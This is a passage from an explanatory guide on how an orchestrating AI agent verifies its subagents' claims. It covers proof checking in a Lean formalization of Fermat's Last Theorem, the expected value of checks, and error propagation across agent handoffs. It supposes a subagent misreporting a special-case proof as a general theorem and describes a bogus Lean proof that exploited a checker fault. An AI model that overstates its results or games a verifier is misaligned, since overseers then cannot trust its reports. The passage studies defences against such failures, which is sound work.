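| Method | They use a tool that returns only half the rows, and add those up | Use another tool, or add up the revenue of each division |
| Interpretation | They count interest income as revenue | Withhold the first agent's definitions and ask the second agent to state its own |
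| Model | They misread the same confusing heading | Use a model from another family |

The orchestrator doesn't always have to change all four. If it suspects that the finance subagent invented the figure, a fresh agent running the same model on the same filing is enough, because two agents are unlikely to invent the same number. If it suspects that the web page is wrong, having a different model read the same page won't help. Changing the model helps only modestly anyway, as in voting.

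Interpretation is the hardest of the four to vary, because an agent may not realise it has made a choice. The satellite project used different programming languages and data structures, which protected it against programming errors but not against a misunderstood code. An orchestrator can ask each agent to quote the definition it used, then compare the definitions as well as the answers. If both agents report $412 million but only one includes interest income, the orchestrator needs to find out why their figures match.

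For these reasons, re-derivation takes a lot of work, so an orchestrator can use it for only some claims (see "Which claims should be checked first when checking is expensive?").

### Work that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, an orchestrator doesn't need a second agent to redo a proof, because a program such as Lean can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem over 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

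The agents worked through a platform called Prove2Me, which linked each statement to the smaller statements its proof depended on. An agent's confident tone or persuasive explanation had no effect on whether Lean accepted its proof. Once Lean had accepted a proof, other agents could build on the result without reading the proof or trusting the agent that wrote it.

Prove2Me checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were true. So when the final theorem's status changed to "Proved", one agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as a single project. That build would have failed if the proof had contained an unproved placeholder or relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms (its basic assumptions).

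Two outside tools then checked the result. One confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version. The other, a separate implementation of Lean's core in a different programming language, accepted every part of the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran the comparison himself.

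These repeated checks address two risks that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes. A verifier may not have run properly on the right piece of work, or its verdict may not separate good work from bad. The satellite project's cross-check ran properly but could not detect a wrong definition. Recompiling the Fermat proof mainly addressed the first risk, and the second checker addressed part of the other.

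Proof software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short, bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a function that extracts part of a text. Given a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition in Lean gave an empty result, while its compiled code gave the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. But the fault was outside the kernel, the core that checks proofs, and the bogus proof relied on an extra axiom that anyone could see by listing its assumptions. Anthropic's requirement that proofs use no axioms beyond three standard ones would have ruled it out.

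### What the proof checker could not settle

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody needed. This was easy to check for the final theorem, because its statement is short and a standard version already existed. The thousands of intermediate statements had no standard versions to compare against, so agents usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them.

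Those reviews sometimes failed. On the last day, an agent approved a false statement after arguing that it was true, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case. That evening, after a colleague objected, an agent rechecked a different statement it had approved and found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side. In both cases the reviewer had followed a plausible argument instead of working out an example. Lean would have kept a false statement out of the finished proof, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time trying to prove it.

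A checked proof can also have a misleading name. The agents proved results named after mathematicians such as Ribet and Mazur only in the special cases the argument needed, and Anthropic tells readers not to cite them as the general theorems. If a subagent reported that it had "proved Ribet's theorem", the orchestrator could have a correct proof of a special case and wrongly believe that the general theorem had been proved.

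Lean also couldn't check the agents' plans. The agents had estimated that one step would take weeks, but an agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. In the November run with 1,000 agents, people made some of the decisions that a proof checker can't assess. Martin explains that the team began with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier project.

An orchestrator can use software in the same limited way on a company report. A program can confirm that a filing contains a particular figure, or that a market share of 14 percent follows from the revenue and the size of the market. It can't determine whether the "revenue" in the filing is the figure the user wanted.

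## Which claims should be checked first when checking is expensive?

An orchestrator that receives two hundred claims can check only some of them. It should consider how much an error would matter as well as how doubtful each claim seems, because some doubtful claims may matter little. A claim that is almost certainly right can still deserve a check if an error in it would ruin the report.

### What a check is worth

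A check is worth making if:

*chance the claim is false × chance the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check*

Suppose the revenue figure has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a check would catch the error 80 percent of the time, and catching it would avoid a loss of 200. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8, so the orchestrator should run it if it costs 5. The loss and the cost must be in the same unit, such as dollars.

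An orchestrator with a limited budget should start with the checks that offer the most value for the resources they use. The table uses made-up numbers for four claims in the finance report.

| Claim | Chance false | Chance of catching it | Loss avoided | Value of check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is gaining market share | 50% | 90% | 60 | 27 | 1 |
| Revenue was $412 million | 5% | 80% | 200 | 8 | 5 |
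| There was no later correction to the accounts | 10% | 40% | 200 | 8 | 10 |
| The financial year ended in December | 1% | 95% | 100 | 0.95 | 2 |

The orchestrator should check the market-share claim first because it can see, just by reading the report, that the claim doesn't follow from the growth figure. It should check the revenue figure next. A search for corrections would be as useful as the revenue check, but it would take more effort than the benefit justifies. An orchestrator will rarely know the benefit and effort of each check precisely, but rough guesses are enough when the differences are this large.

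Checking a claim uses resources that the system could have used for other work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a mathematical model of work passing between agents, in which the tokens for a check come out of the next agent's budget. In this model, a check is worthwhile only if it prevents more failures than the agent would have avoided by using those tokens for its own work.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

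A check has no value if the orchestrator would do the same thing whatever the result. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents that rely on stored information. The paper's example is a shipping address that an agent saved sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use it unchecked for some printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The address is equally reliable in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check it from a reliability score alone.

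The choice also includes not using the claim at all. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the revenue figure is wrong, using a wrong figure would cost 200, and leaving the figure out would cost 20. A check costs 1.8 and gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time, whether the figure is right or wrong. The orchestrator has three options:

- Using the figure unchecked costs 10 percent of 200, or 20, on average.
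- Leaving it out costs 20.
- Checking it costs 7.4 on average. This consists of 1.8 for the check, 3.6 for the 18 percent of cases where the check rejects the figure and the orchestrator leaves it out, and 2 for the 1 percent of cases where a wrong figure passes.

Checking is the best option here, but that depends on the size of the loss a wrong figure would cause. If the loss would be less than 60, the orchestrator should use the figure unchecked. If it would be more than 1,460, the orchestrator should leave the figure out without checking, because a figure that passed would still have a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong. Unless the check is perfect, a larger loss therefore favors checking only up to a point.

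Wang and colleagues built a program that makes this calculation before an agent acts. In simulated tasks, it spent 33.9 percent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither allowed a harmful action based on outdated information. In a second environment, the program spent 21.3 percent less, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks (28 percent, compared with 30.5 percent).

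The program also had to consider checks in pairs. Using a figure of $412 million, for example, may be justified only after confirming both that the document contains it and that the document covers the right year. In one configuration, the program approved 17 percent of safe actions when it considered one check at a time, and all of them when it could plan two.

Language models often make this decision badly without such a program. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test one of two partners. A test was worth its price in 42 scenarios. In the other 32, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, 61 of which could not have improved any later decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 also skipped 8 of the 42 useful tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better,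 choosing the best action at every stage in 96.9 percent of the full set of 324 scenarios.

Giving the models exact probabilities helped less than one might expect. In a smaller set of scenarios, Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. It is probably safer to have ordinary software calculate the value of each check than to ask a model to judge it from the probabilities, although Chu and Huang didn't test this.

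### Claims that other claims rest on

The simple rule treats each claim separately, so it undervalues checking claims that later work depends on. Suppose a wrong revenue figure would cause a loss of 50 if it appeared only in the finance section. With the same 5 and 80 percent chances as before, the check is worth 2, which is less than its cost of 5. If the market-share estimate and the comparison with the chief executive's pay also use the figure, and the error adds a loss of 75 in each, the total loss is 200 and the check is worth 8.

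To count these dependent claims, the orchestrator needs a record of which claims depend on which. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that builds one as it works, linking raw data to calculations and each claim to the data or claims behind it. An auditor can follow these links back from a conclusion to its source, and an orchestrator can also follow them forward to see how much work would be wrong if a claim were false.

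A single check can also settle several claims. Opening the filing may confirm the revenue, the growth rate and the financial year at once. If checking each claim is worth 2 units of effort, opening the filing is worth 6, which justifies a check that takes 5 units even though no single claim would.

If a check shows that a claim is false, the orchestrator should next check the claims that relied on it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) gives some evidence for this approach. It describes a system that tests artificial websites built for training agents. When the system aimed its checks at the kinds of defect most likely to be affected by other defects, 87.4 percent of tasks were workable, compared with 70.4 percent for a single model that used nearly the same number of tokens.

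### Checking before figures become prose

An error also becomes harder to find as agents build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this in a chain of four agents that wrote financial analyses. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into prose, and a Reviewer checked the result for internal consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text.

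The researchers planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then tried to find the errors at each stage, both by having GPT-4o look for suspicious claims without seeing the filings and by having a simple program compare the numbers with reference values.

| Text examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
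|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final text | 50.9% | 67.1% |

A reader can compare "$412 million" directly with a filing, but once an agent has turned it into "a market share of 14 percent", the reader has to work backwards to find the error. Part of the decline, though, is probably because the percentages count all 346 planted errors, including any that a later agent had already dropped from the text, where no checker could find them. In a later experiment, about 39 percent of the errors disappeared before the final report without any checking.

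That experiment compared three versions of the chain, this time running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one checked the finished report, and one checked the text at each of the three handoffs between agents.

| Result | No checks | Final check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
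| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the handoff checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only flag errors. A final check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better.

The check at the first handoff caught 75.4 percent of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9 percent. The third caught only 10.7 percent, which Singh and Pawar take as a sign that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are in prose. But only 24.6 percent of the errors were still in the text by then, so the third check caught about two in five of those. Late checks are less useful than early ones, but more useful than the 10.7 percent suggests.

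The handoff checks could also compare each number with a reference value, which an orchestrator often lacks. If it already had the correct revenue figure, it wouldn't need a subagent to find it. Without reference values, even the best of the five models tested, Qwen3.5-397B, found only 87.0 percent of the errors in the Researcher's figures. The models were better at finding wrong percentages than wrong dollar amounts, which were often plausible for a large company.

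Report quality fell partly because agents didn't always use the corrections. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed the false number but the next agent didn't insert the right one. The quality score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false number could still score well. When an orchestrator finds an error, it should put the correct value directly into the next brief.

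Correcting an error later also leaves more work to repair. *From Spark to Fire* counted how many rounds of contaminated work had accumulated before a correction. The average was 1.0 when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. For the company report, the best time to check the $412 million figure is before the orchestrator puts it in another subagent's brief.

### A layer that tracks claims

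*From Spark to Fire* also describes software that applies such checks to every message between agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It then gives each claim one of three labels:

- **Green** means that the confirmed claims support it. The software passes it on.
- **Red** means that it contradicts a confirmed claim. The software returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. If the claim is still red after a set number of attempts, the software removes it.
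- **Yellow** means that the confirmed claims neither support nor contradict it. What happens next depends on the checking policy.

The first policy, called Speed in the tests, passes on yellow claims with a warning and records them as unverified. The Balanced policy checks yellow claims only when they come from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make decisions. The Strict policy checks all yellow claims, using a language model and outside evidence.

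In a star, the finance subagent's $412 million figure would be a yellow claim. Under Balanced, it would reach the orchestrator with a warning, and the software would check it only if the orchestrator repeated it in its own message, which is when the claim could spread to other subagents.

The researchers planted false claims in three agent frameworks and compared the policies with asking each agent to review its own message before sending it. A run counts as a safe completion if it produces a usable result without the false claim.

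| Policy | Runs free of the false claim | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion | Time per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

Speed brings most of the improvement. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, moving from Speed to Balanced takes roughly 320,000 more tokens for each additional safe completion, and moving from Balanced to Strict takes about 1.3 million more. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on the loss from a failed run.

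In LangGraph, the framework in the test that is most like an orchestrator with subagents, Speed was weaker than these averages suggest. When the false claim came with a phrase such as "per company policy", Speed produced a safe completion in 58.3 percent of runs, compared with 85.8 percent for Balanced and 85.0 percent for Strict. Balanced used about as many tokens as Strict in LangGraph, perhaps because so many messages came from the central agent.

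The software also has to block the false claims it finds. When the researchers turned off blocking, only 3.1 percent of runs stayed free of the false claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no protection, even though the system used almost five times as many tokens. The full version relied on a knowledge base the researchers built themselves. Without a comparable source, an orchestrator using this software would have many yellow claims.

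### What spot checks reveal

The decision rule requires an estimate of how often a subagent is wrong. An orchestrator can get one by running a grounded check on a random sample of the subagent's claims. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious claims would overestimate the subagent's error rate.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 2 of 20 sampled claims are false, the best estimate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. Even if *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Thirty correct claims therefore rule out error rates above about 10 percent, and it takes about three hundred to rule out rates above 1 percent.

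Spot checks easily miss rare errors. Suppose 3 of the 200 claims in the five reports are unfounded. An orchestrator that checks 40 at random will miss all three about half the time. Spot checks are useful for judging a subagent, but the orchestrator should still check the most important claims individually.

Spot checks can also show that errors aren't where the orchestrator expected. An orchestrator that uses voting might check the closest votes first, since a unanimous vote seems safer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when checking the closest votes first works for nine voters who are normally each wrong 20 percent of the time. In 10 percent of cases, a shared problem such as a bad source makes them wrong much more often. The orchestrator can check about a quarter of the votes, and its checks are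 wrong 2 percent of the time. The table shows how often the final answer is wrong.

| Voters' error rate when they share a problem | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

At the higher error rate, checking close votes is worse than checking at random. Unanimous votes are then wrong 24 percent of the time, because a bad source often misleads all nine voters, so the orchestrator should check them first. It can't tell which row of the table applies to its own subagents unless its spot checks include both close and unanimous votes.

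Ordinary work can provide similar information with little extra effort. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both had a slightly lower initial cost (1.837 compared with 1.860), but it showed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced the expected cost over all three stages from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower initial cost in 14 of 15 such scenarios. In a programming task, an orchestrator can similarly test each subagent's code separately before combining it, so that a failed test shows which subagent made the mistake.

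### Acting while a claim is still in doubt

If a claim takes too many resources to check, the orchestrator can carry it forward and mark it as uncertain. The mark should include the reason for the doubt because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a single confidence score can show that something is risky but often not why, or what to do about it. If the tool returned an empty page, the orchestrator can try again, and if two filings give different figures, it can compare the years. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it and the reliability of its source. An orchestrator could then reconsider the claim if one of these changes.

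Asking the subagent for evidence can make a check easy enough to be worthwhile. Suppose finding the revenue figure in a long filing takes 5 units of effort, but opening a cited page takes 1. A check worth 2 units is then worthwhile only if the subagent supplies the page number. The orchestrator can also specify in advance what evidence it will accept. In *PRIME* (2026), a fixed set of rules lists the evidence that would justify each conclusion, and a ledger records the result of every check. Anyone with the rules and the ledger can confirm that a conclusion meets the requirements without trusting the agent that reached it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that similarly attaches evidence to its verdict and lists what it could not resolve, so the orchestrator knows what remains to be checked.

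Sometimes the orchestrator can choose an action that is safe whether the claim is true or false. For example, if revenue of $412 million gives a market share of 14 percent, revenue of $389 million gives about 13 percent. If the orchestrator only needs to report that the share is "less than a fifth of the market", it can use either figure without a check. It can also put off actions that are hard to undo, such as sending the report to investors, while it continues with the rest of the work. This is worthwhile only if the delay would do less harm than the expected harm from acting now.

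The remaining option is to ask a person, who may have access to a source that the agents lack or the authority to accept a risk. To save the person time, the orchestrator should ask a specific question and supply the evidence, for example "Which of these two figures is for the year you want?" with a link to each page. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies how to limit the use of a slower check, such as human review. A quick check scores each answer, and the system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and uses the slower check only for those in between. In tests on mathematics and sequential decisions, this was about as reliable as using the slower check every time. But the method depends on the quick check giving wrong answers lower scores, and a blind check may give a high score to a plausible invented figure.

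Quick checks can also waste a person's time when errors are rare. Suppose 2 percent of citations are false, and a model flags 90 percent of the false ones and 10 percent of the genuine ones. For every 100 citations, it will flag 1.8 false ones and 9.8 genuine ones, so 84 percent of its warnings will be false alarms. An orchestrator that deleted every flagged citation would lose about five genuine ones for each false one it removed. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check citations, concludes that such checks are useful mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the warnings.
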